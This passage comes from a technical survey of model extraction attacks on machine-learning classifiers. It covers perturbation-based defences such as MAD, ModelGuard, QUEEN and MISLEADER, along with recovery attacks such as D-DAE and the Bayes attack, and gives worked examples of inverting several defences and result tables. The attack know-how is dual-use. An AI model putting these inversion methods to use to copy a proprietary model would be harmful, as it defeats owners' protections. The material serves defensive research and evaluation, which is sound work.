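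A journal extension, *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024), tested this approach on five datasets and four defences. It reports that recovery improved the copy's accuracy by up to 82.42%, though the typical gain may be much smaller. It also reports promising results against unknown defences on services hosted by Microsoft Azure and Face++, a face recognition company. Because the defences were unknown, this is weak evidence that either company deliberately altered its probabilities.

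### The best possible guess

Tang and colleagues asked what the best recovery would be if the attacker knew the defence exactly. Several true vectors may lead to the same returned vector, so the attacker must choose an estimate r without knowing which one is right. If the i-th candidate is yᵢ and has probability wᵢ, the expected squared error is

Σᵢ wᵢ ‖r − yᵢ‖².

Setting the gradient with respect to r to zero gives

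r = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ.

The best guess under squared error is therefore the average of all the true vectors that would produce the returned one, weighted by how likely each is. This is the Bayes estimator, and Tang and colleagues call the method the Bayes attack.

In the worked example for reverse sigmoid, the defense returns (0.61, 0.15, 0.10, 0.14) for at least three different true vectors. If these three are the only candidates and are equally likely, the expected true vector is their average, (0.869, 0.050, 0.035, 0.046).

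| Possible true vector | L1 distance from the returned vector | L1 distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.15, 0.0499, 0.0001) | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| (0.8093, 0.00003, 0.0523, 0.1383) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| (0.9976, 0.000002, 0.0024, 0.00001) | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Whichever candidate is true, the average is closer to the true probabilities than the returned vector is, although it matches none of the candidates. The estimate also depends on the weights. If the attacker thinks the target is usually almost certain of its predictions, and so gives the third candidate a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the estimate is within 0.08 of the third candidate but 0.35 from the first.

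Plain MAD is much easier to invert, because it adds exactly ε/2 to one class and scales down all the others equally. Once the attacker guesses which class it raised, the rest follows by arithmetic. For the answer (0.51, 0.14, 0.35) with ε = 0.5, the possibilities are:

- If MAD raised class 3, the true vector was (0.70, 0.20, 0.10).
- If it raised class 1, the true vector was (0.26, 0.22, 0.53).
- It cannot have raised class 2, because that class would have started below zero.

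An attacker who knows the stand-in can also rule out the second possibility. With the one-layer stand-in from that example, MAD always raises the least likely class. Class 1 is not the least likely in (0.26, 0.22, 0.53), so only the true vector remains.

Adding classes barely helps the defender. The raised class must have a returned probability of at least ε/2, so at this budget no more than four classes could be the raised one, even if the classifier has 256. At ε = 0.99, no more than two could be. The same arithmetic can restore a top label that MAD has changed, which an attacker who sees only labels cannot do. This method fails only when the budget lets MAD replace the entire output.

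### Results on the older defences

The full Bayes attack would need a table of every possible set of true answers and its altered version, which is far too large to build. Tang and colleagues instead tested a partial version that treats each answer separately and uses a table of one million sampled vectors. To recover an answer, the attacker finds the entries whose altered versions nearly match the altered answer received, then averages their true versions.

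They compared this with D-DAE, skipping its first step because they assumed the attacker already knew the defence. Reverse sigmoid and MAD were limited to an L1 distance of about 1.0, and MAD also had to keep the top label. Adaptive misinformation had neither limit. All the attackers below used Knockoff Nets with 50,000 images, and the figures are the copies' accuracies in percent.

| Target | Copy without defence | Defence | Altered answers used directly | Labels only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
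|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0 | Reverse sigmoid | 76.9 | 72.5 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| | | MAD | 66.2 | 72.5 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| | | Adaptive misinformation | 76.2 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 82.8 |
| CUB200 | 71.3 | Reverse sigmoid | 57.7 | 49.1 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| | | MAD | 49.9 | 49.1 | 60.9 | 71.2 |
| | | Adaptive misinformation | 52.1 | 27.3 | 39.1 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | Reverse sigmoid | 62.8 | 55.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
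| | | MAD | 59.4 | 55.5 | 63.1 | 65.3 |
| | | Adaptive misinformation | 63.5 | 52.8 | 61.9 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | Reverse sigmoid | 84.9 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| | | MAD | 83.6 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 87.2 |
| | | Adaptive misinformation | 82.8 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 87.1 |

The partial Bayes attack brings every copy's accuracy to within a point of that of a copy made from an undefended model. On CUB200, where the three defences lower the copy's accuracy by 14 to 21 points, the attack recovers nearly all of the loss. D-DAE is less effective, but in every test against reverse sigmoid and MAD it still produces a more accurate copy than training on the altered probabilities does. Against MAD, it recovers 83% of the lost accuracy on Caltech256, about half on CUB200 and CIFAR-100, and a third on CIFAR-10.

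These results do not contradict Lee and colleagues' failure to invert reverse sigmoid, because their perturbation was much stronger. It more than halved the CIFAR-10 copy's agreement with the target, whereas the milder version here reduced the copy's accuracy by only 2.4 points. With larger perturbation budgets, Tang and colleagues found that the older defences began to resist the partial Bayes attack only at very large L1 distances, such as those above 1.5.

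Recovery was less complete when the attacker used a variant of JBDA that grows 50,000 synthetic images from 1,000 real ones. Against MAD on Caltech256, the partial Bayes attack raised the copy's accuracy from 8.5% to 36.3%, but a copy of the undefended model reached 63.2%. Against reverse sigmoid and adaptive misinformation, the same attack brought the copy's Caltech256 accuracy almost back to the undefended level. The attacker uses the copy to design later images, so early mistakes may have affected the rest of the attack, though this does not explain why MAD held up better than the other defenses.

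### What the attacker already knew

The partial Bayes results probably overstate what a real attacker could do, because Tang and colleagues used the target's true probability vectors to build the table. They drew 20 random vectors centred on each of the 50,000 true vectors, then applied the defence to all of them. A real attacker does not have the true vectors and so could not draw these samples.

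Tang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the attacker does not know which true vector belongs to which image, and because the samples are spread out enough to imitate real uncertainty. But the matching step may largely reveal these matches, and the samples are quite close to the truth, especially when there are many classes. Around a true probability of 0.7, their standard deviation is about 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.01 on Caltech256.

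This problem is clearer with adaptive misinformation, whose answers to flagged queries contain almost nothing of the target's true vector. The partial Bayes attack still restored the copies to the undefended level, most likely because a returned vector matched the table entries made for the same image and the attack then took the true answer from the table. D-DAE, which learned from other classifiers, produced a worse copy than direct training did on three of the four datasets.

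For reverse sigmoid and MAD, the partial Bayes results show that the altered vectors still contain enough information to pick out something close to the true probabilities from a million candidates, but not that an attacker could assemble those candidates. D-DAE better indicates the practical threat because its examples come from classifiers that the attacker could train.

However, D-DAE also benefited from an assumption Tang and colleagues made for all their recovery attacks, that the attacker knows every detail of the defence. For reverse sigmoid, this means knowing the formula and two numbers, which an attacker might guess. For MAD, it includes the weights of the defender's stand-in, and for adaptive misinformation, a whole secret network. Tang and colleagues' attackers are what *Neural Honeytrace* calls "oracle" attackers, who know everything about the defence, as opposed to "adaptive"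 attackers, who know only its type.

Trying to recover the true probabilities can also make the copy less accurate. *Neural Honeytrace* alters answers to plant a watermark in the copy, and a CIFAR-10 copy trained directly on those answers reached 83.2% accuracy. Using D-DAE lowered this to 61.1%, while the partial Bayes attack raised it to 85.8%. An attacker with some labelled test images could notice such a drop and train on the answers as received instead.

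In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the attacker has not prepared for the defence in use. They attacked encoders, which turn an image into a long list of numbers that customers use for their own tasks. The defences kept only the largest numbers, rounded the numbers or added random noise. Like D-DAE, BESA identifies the defence and then applies a network trained to undo it. The defences are easy to recognise because one leaves many zeros and another leaves few decimal places.

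When BESA had trained on the defences in use, it raised the copy's accuracy by up to 24.6 points on MNIST (from 71.2% to 95.9%) and by 5 to 11 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The main comparison does not include undefended encoders, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy lost to the defences BESA recovered.

When Ren and colleagues trained BESA without the defence it would face, it still raised the copies' scores by 3 to 18 points. This suggests that an attacker can gain something without knowing the exact defence. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because some copies made without BESA, which BESA's training should not affect, scored about 25 points lower than copies made with the same attack, dataset and type of defence in the main comparison.

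In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe two recovery attacks, D-DAE and the partial Bayes attack, as the greatest threats to their own defence.

### Recovery and gradient redirection

No one seems to have tested GRAD² against these attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained their copies directly on the altered probabilities, and Tang and colleagues cite the method but did not test it.

Its greedy rule suggests that recovery would depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the stand-in. In the three-class example, gradient redirection returned (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) at a budget of 0.5. The rule moved 0.25 from one class to another, and four true vectors are possible:

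- (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the actual one;
- (0.45, 0.45, 0.10);
- (0.20, 0.45, 0.35);
- (0.20, 0.20, 0.60).

If the attacker considers all four possibilities equally likely, the Bayes estimate is their average, about (0.39, 0.33, 0.29). This is the best guess over all four, but it can be a poor guess for one of them. On this input, its L1 distance from the true probabilities is 0.63, compared with 0.50 for the returned vector.

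An attacker who knew the stand-in could do much better. In GRAD², the order in which the rule adds and removes probability depends on the stand-in and the image, but not on the target's answer. The attacker could therefore work out which class gained probability and which lost it, and reverse the change exactly. But if the rule reduced some classes to zero, the attacker could work out only the total probability removed, not how much each class lost.

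## Is there a perturbation that cannot be undone?

Recovery attacks succeed when an altered vector could have come from only a few plausible true vectors. Tang and colleagues created the partial Bayes attack while developing a defence, ModelGuard, which has two versions. ModelGuard-W returns the most misleading vector the budget allows. ModelGuard-S returns the same vector for many different inputs, so the attacker cannot tell which true vector it came from.

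### The most misleading vector

ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trains directly on the returned probabilities ỹ. A copy that learned them perfectly would have a loss of −Σₖ yₖ log ỹₖ on the true answers, and the defender would like to make this as large as possible. That is a hard optimization problem, so Tang and colleagues swap the two vectors and maximize

−Σₖ ỹₖ log yₖ.

Lee and colleagues designed reverse sigmoid to increase the same quantity. This quantity is a weighted sum of the returned probabilities, so a standard linear-programming solver can find its exact maximum among probability vectors that stay within the budget and keep the top label.

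For a true output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.5, the solver moves 0.25 from class 1 to class 3 and returns (0.45, 0.20, 0.35). Gradient redirection gave the same vector but needed a surrogate model to find it. At a budget of 1, the best choice is to give all three classes equal probability, because no other class may exceed class 1.

The table gives the accuracy of copies made with Knockoff Nets when the budget was 1.

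| Target | No defence | Altered answers used directly | Labels only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 56.0% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 80.8% |
| CUB200 | 71.3% | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 53.1% | 55.5% | 49.4% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 75.1% | 83.5% | 63.8% | 85.6% |

An attacker who trusts the returned probabilities gets a much less accurate copy under this defense than under MAD, where the copy reached 66.2% accuracy on Caltech256 and 49.9% on CUB200. But partial Bayes recovers most of the lost accuracy.

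D-DAE, the more realistic recovery attack, made the copies even worse, so these results don't show that a real attacker could undo ModelGuard-W. A real attacker has little need to undo it, since training on labels alone works better than training on the altered answers for all four targets.

### Many answers, one vector

ModelGuard-S keeps a list of stored vectors for each top label. The lists start empty, and the service handles each query as follows:

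1. Compute the true vector and find the list for its top label.
2. If no vector on that list is within an L1 distance of ε, add the true vector to the end.
3. Return the first vector on the list that is within ε.

Here are four queries to a four-class target with ε = 1. Class 1 is the top label each time, and the last query repeats the second.

| Query | True vector | What the service does | Returned vector |
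|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0) | stores it, because the list is empty | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0) |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40, 0) | finds the first stored vector at a distance of 0.60 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0) |
| 3 | (0.38, 0, 0.37, 0.25) | stores it, because the first stored vector is 1.04 away | (0.38, 0, 0.37, 0.25) |
| 4 | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40, 0) | finds the first stored vector again | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0) |

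The example needs four classes. With three, every vector that gives class 1 the highest probability is within 0.8 of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the service would never store a second vector for that label.

Returning the nearest stored vector would leak information, even though it might seem better for customers. Query 4 is 0.50 from the second stored vector, so the service would return that one, although it gave the same image a different answer earlier. The attacker could average the two answers to get (0.54, 0.10, 0.235, 0.125), which is 0.33 from the truth instead of 0.60. Returning the first match prevents this because new vectors go to the end of the list, so the first match for a given input never changes.

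Each stored vector is the true answer to one query. An attacker who was the only customer would know that any vector appearing for the first time was unaltered. This reveals little, because the lists soon stop growing. In a test with ε = 1.5, the service stored only a few hundred vectors over 50,000 queries, most of them in the first 4,000.

Which vector comes first matters more to honest customers. If the first image of a class gets a nearly certain answer, as is common, any later answer for that class with a top probability of at least about 0.5 is within 1 of the stored vector, so it also comes back as nearly certain. A clinic that sends doubtful scans to a doctor would then fail to send a scan the classifier was only 55% sure about. With two classes and ε = 1, each label has only one stored vector, so the confidence carries no information beyond the label.

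### What the entropy bound guarantees

Tang and colleagues support ModelGuard-S with a lower bound on the attacker's recovery error. Let r be any estimate of the true vector y that the attacker computes from the returned vector. For a single answer, the bound is

E‖r − y‖² ≥ (d / 2πe) · exp(2h / d).

Here d is the number of probabilities that can vary freely, and h is the entropy of y given the returned vector, a measure of the attacker's remaining uncertainty. If y is equally likely to be anywhere in some region, h is the logarithm of the region's volume. The more true vectors that could have produced a returned vector, the larger the error that no attacker can avoid.

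The bound is useful only if d is K − 1, because the probabilities sum to 1 and any K − 1 of them determine the last. Tang and colleagues' proof treats all K as free. In K dimensions, the valid vectors form a flat sheet with no volume, so h is minus infinity and the lower bound on the error is zero. Taking the entropy over K − 1 of the probabilities fixes this, and the bound still holds for all K because the squared error on K − 1 of them can't exceed the total.

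With two classes, d is 1. If the attacker knows only that the top probability is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1, then h = ln 0.5 and the bound is 0.25/(2πe), or about 0.015. The best guess for that probability is 0.75, which has a mean squared error of 0.021, so the bound is fairly close to what an attacker can achieve.

The bound holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it fails for the first appearance of each stored vector, where the attacker may know the answer exactly. If the entropy covers the whole sequence of answers, as in Tang and colleagues' version, those exact answers make the entropy minus infinity again. The bound therefore has to be limited to answers that reuse a stored vector.

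It also assumes that the attacker learns about y only from the returned vectors. A real attacker has the images too, and can compare the vectors returned for similar images. A large recovery error also doesn't guarantee an inaccurate copy of the classifier, because every returned vector still has the correct top label.

### Results under the strongest attack

For each defence, Tang and colleagues reported the most accurate copy that any of their attacks produced. The label-only service returns just the top label, and the rounding service keeps one decimal place of each probability.

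| Target | No defence | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Label-only service | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 80.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| CUB200 | 71.3% | 67.7% | 55.6% | 53.3% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 62.5% | 59.7% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.2% | 87.4% |

ModelGuard-S is a much stronger defense than ModelGuard-W on the first two targets. It lowers the copy's accuracy by 15.7 points on CUB200 but by only 2.5 on CIFAR-10, where labels alone are nearly enough to make a good copy.

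Rounding also maps many true vectors to one, but it protects poorly. It leaves far more distinct vectors than ModelGuard-S does, so each one covers a smaller range of possible true vectors. Tang and colleagues found that storing more vectors in ModelGuard-S also reduced the recovery error and produced better copies of the model.

ModelGuard-S can't protect a model better than the label-only service does, because the attacker can use only its labels, though it appears to do better on three of the four targets. The best attack on the label-only service was smoothing, which would give the same 75.8% on Caltech256, 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and 86.2% on CIFAR-10 against ModelGuard-S. ModelGuard-S does give customers some confidence information while protecting the model about as well.

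Even that tradeoff looks worse against the JBDA variant, which generates its own images. The best Caltech256 copy reached 43.3% under ModelGuard-S and 32.0% under the label-only service, which also protected the other three targets better.

No one seems to have published an attack aimed specifically at ModelGuard-S since 2024. In 2026, Ullah and Khojasteh tested their own accuracy-preserving defence by comparing copies trained on its altered probabilities with copies trained on the labels alone. The copies trained on the probabilities were 17.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, so an attacker would just use the labels.

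Ullah and Khojasteh argue that recovery attacks can learn to undo a perturbation that follows a fixed formula, while theirs depends on a hidden stand-in model and changes with every query. This may help, but MAD also uses a hidden stand-in model, and D-DAE still recovered part of the lost accuracy when the attacker knew its weights.

### Noise that training averages away

Some perturbations disappear without any explicit recovery step, because training a copy already averages over many answers. In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analyse this effect, mostly for targets that return a single number. They measure a defence by the copy's worst-case squared error after n queries, and compare defences at the same U, the average squared change to the answers.

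In one case, the attacker predicts the output for a new input by averaging the answers to the most similar queries. If the target has m input variables and its output changes at a bounded rate, the error of the attacker's copy shrinks as follows, ignoring constant factors.

| Defence | Copy's error |
|---|---|
| None | at most n^(−2/m) |
| Independent noise on each answer | (U/n)^(2/(m+2)) |
| The same constant added to every answer | U |

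The attacker can cancel independent errors by averaging them, but averaging leaves a constant shift of 0.1 unchanged, so the copy stays at least 0.1 away from the target however many queries the attacker sends. Against this attacker, no defence with the same U can beat the constant shift by more than a constant factor.

Between these extremes, the defender can add noise whose correlation falls slowly with the distance between queries, for instance as k^(−0.2) for two queries k apart. Averaging 10,000 of these correlated errors leaves about 22% of the variance, compared with 0.01% if the errors were independent.

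Similarly, if a service randomly flips fewer than half of the labels for a two-class target with a straight decision boundary, the copy's error shrinks at the same rate as it would with no defence. If the service instead moves the boundary slightly, the errors are all in the same direction, and the copy learns the moved boundary.

Coordinated perturbations can be even more effective when the defender knows how the attacker will train. If the attacker fits a polynomial and chooses its degree automatically, a defence called Order Disguise adds a small component of higher degree to the answers. The attacker then chooses too high a degree, and the resulting curve fits badly elsewhere. In a simulation with a quadratic target, this was the only defence that made the copy's error larger than the average change to the answers.

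These rates are a poor guide to image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and with m that large, n^(−2/m) is still 0.99 after 50,000 queries. The theory therefore allows theft to fail even without a defence, but in practice theft succeeds. The theory is more useful for showing that errors must be consistent with one another to persist through training. Mazeika and colleagues pushed every answer in one shared direction for the same reason.

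Independent noise does make the answer to one particular input harder to recover. In their work on Caliber, Wang and colleagues prove that reducing the noise variance by a factor of M takes at least M repeated queries, whatever method the attacker uses. But the attacker trains the copy on many different inputs at once, and Wang and colleagues leave open the minimum number of queries needed to steal the model.

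### Misleading Shift

*Model Privacy* also tests these ideas on a classifier that labels comments as normal or toxic. The classifier was trained on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The attacker sent it 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 comments, taken from either the same collection or a different set of offensive posts, and trained a small network on the classifier's outputs.

Without a defence, 1,000 queries from the same collection were enough to train a copy with 85% accuracy. Wang and colleagues estimate that at one cent per query, an attacker could get 90% of the target's performance for $10, while having people label the original training data would cost more than $1,000.

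Neither reverse sigmoid nor random shuffling of the probabilities did much to stop model stealing. Adaptive misinformation helped a little, but less when the attacker sent many queries or used comments similar to the target's training data.

Misleading Shift did much better. The defender finds the class k that is most often the top label across the attacker's queries, multiplies its probability by e^δ in every answer, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With δ = 1 and "normal" as the most common top label, two answers change as follows.

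| True answer (normal, toxic) | Returned answer |
|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.95) | (0.13, 0.87) |
| (0.30, 0.70) | (0.54, 0.46) |

The copy learned to label nearly every comment as normal. Its F1 score was close to zero because it found almost none of the toxic comments. The second row shows the harm to honest customers, since the service now labels a probably toxic comment as normal. With δ = 1, this happens to any toxic comment that the target gives at least a 27% chance of being normal.

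The method requires the service to have all of the attacker's queries before it answers the first one, so that it can count the top labels. The service must also know which queries are the attacker's to avoid perturbing other users' outputs. A live service could guess the most common class from earlier traffic, but Wang and colleagues leave defences for queries that arrive one at a time as an open problem.

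Averaging cannot remove this perturbation, but an attacker who knows k and δ can undo it by dividing the probability of class k by e^δ and rescaling. They could probably estimate both values from a few dozen comments they had labelled themselves.

### Reversing the gradient after enough queries

QUEEN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures how much of each class a customer has explored. A small network maps the target's internal features for each image to a point on a plane. The service draws a circle around the centre of each class's training images, with a radius equal to their average distance from it. Images near the centre are the most useful for training a copy, so the service treats queries inside the circle as sensitive.

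At first, the service truthfully answers sensitive queries, which are those inside the circle, and marks a small disc around each one as explored. Once the discs cover more than a set share of the circle, it starts returning probability vectors meant to reverse the copy's training. For queries outside the circle, it shifts the image's features close to a decision boundary without changing the label.

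To reverse training, the service averages the outputs of several stand-ins to estimate the copy's current output p. Training on the true answer y changes the copy's scores in the direction y − p, so training on 2p − y would change them in the opposite direction. For y = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), 2p − y is (−0.03, 0.47, 0.57), which is not a valid answer because its first entry is negative. The service instead returns the valid vector closest to it in direction, (0, 0.45, 0.55). Unlike MAD, QUEEN has no perturbation budget, so it can return this answer even though its L1 distance from the truth is 1.4 and its top label is wrong.

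Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN against Knockoff Nets and JBDA, combined with direct training, label-only training, smoothing and recovery attacks. These are the results for Knockoff Nets. The last two columns give the best copy from any attack.

| Target | Target's accuracy, without → with QUEEN | Copy, no defence | QUEEN, direct training | QUEEN, labels only | QUEEN, strongest attack | Label-only service, strongest attack |
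|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% → 90.0% | 87.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.1% → 74.2% | 66.7% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| CUB200 | 82.4% → 80.7% | 80.8% | 0.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| Caltech256 | 86.8% → 83.2% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 69.4% | 72.4% | 76.0% |

Copies trained directly on the perturbed probabilities are exactly as accurate as guessing, which suggests that they assign every image to the same class. Any attacker would notice this and try something else. Switching to labels brings the CIFAR-10 copy back to 81.2% accuracy, and recovery attacks do even better.

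QUEEN can protect a model better than a label-only service can because it changes some labels, but this makes the predictions customers receive less accurate. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the best copy's accuracy by one point more than the label-only service does, and lowers the target's by 2.7 points. On Caltech256, the extra drop in the copy's accuracy is about equal to the drop in the target's. The tradeoff is better on CUB200, where the copy loses 6.3 points more than it does under the label-only service and the target loses 1.7.

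The paper compares QUEEN only with ModelGuard-W, on the grounds that ModelGuard-W usually beats ModelGuard-S. That is true against direct training, but Tang and colleagues found that ModelGuard-S does better against the strongest attacks.

Chen and colleagues also repeat the entropy bound as support for QUEEN, but they don't calculate how much entropy QUEEN leaves, and it returns some answers unaltered. A second theorem is meant to limit how good a copy can get from a given number of truthful answers. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which shows how many samples are enough to estimate a model's error reliably, but not that a copy trained on fewer must be bad.

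A busy honest customer could explore a class as thoroughly as an attacker and start getting reversed answers. An attacker with several accounts could stay under the limit on each one. Chen and colleagues suggest catching such attackers by detecting shared internet addresses.

### A classifier trained to be hard to copy

Another way to stop attackers from recovering the true probabilities is not to have any hidden ones. In MISLEADER, Cheng and colleagues replace the target with new networks and return their actual output. Training alternates between two steps:

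- A simulated attacker trains a copy on the new network's answers to cropped, recoloured and otherwise altered versions of the defender's images.
- The new network learns to match the original target and the correct labels on normal images, while moving its answers to the altered images away from the simulated copy's.

The service trains three networks with different architectures this way and returns the average of their probabilities. Mixing architectures should help because, in tests against single networks, copies did best when they had the same architecture as the original network.

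The tests covered Knockoff Nets and two data-free attacks, one using probabilities and the other only labels. The table gives the copy's accuracy without and with the defence. The data-free copies used a ResNet-18 network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free, probabilities | 87.4% → 40.7% | 58.7% → 15.3% |
| Data-free, labels only | 84.7% → 71.0% | 72.6% → 55.8% |
| Knockoff Nets | 85.4% → 54.9% | 53.0% → 28.8% |

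Honest customers lost no accuracy. The new service scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9% for the original target, probably because averaging several networks usually improves accuracy.

The Knockoff Nets results are impressive, but the undefended figures match those in Kariyappa and colleagues' 2021 ensemble paper to the decimal and were probably taken from it. Some of the difference between the defended and undefended figures may therefore be due to different targets or training settings. Like most of these defences, MISLEADER is weak against label-only attacks, in which the copies kept more than three quarters of their undefended accuracy.

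MISLEADER's baselines do not include ModelGuard or QUEEN, and none of the three attacks involves correcting the answers before training. An attacker could still train similar ensembles on public data and learn how their probabilities differ from an ordinary classifier's, much as D-DAE does with other defences.
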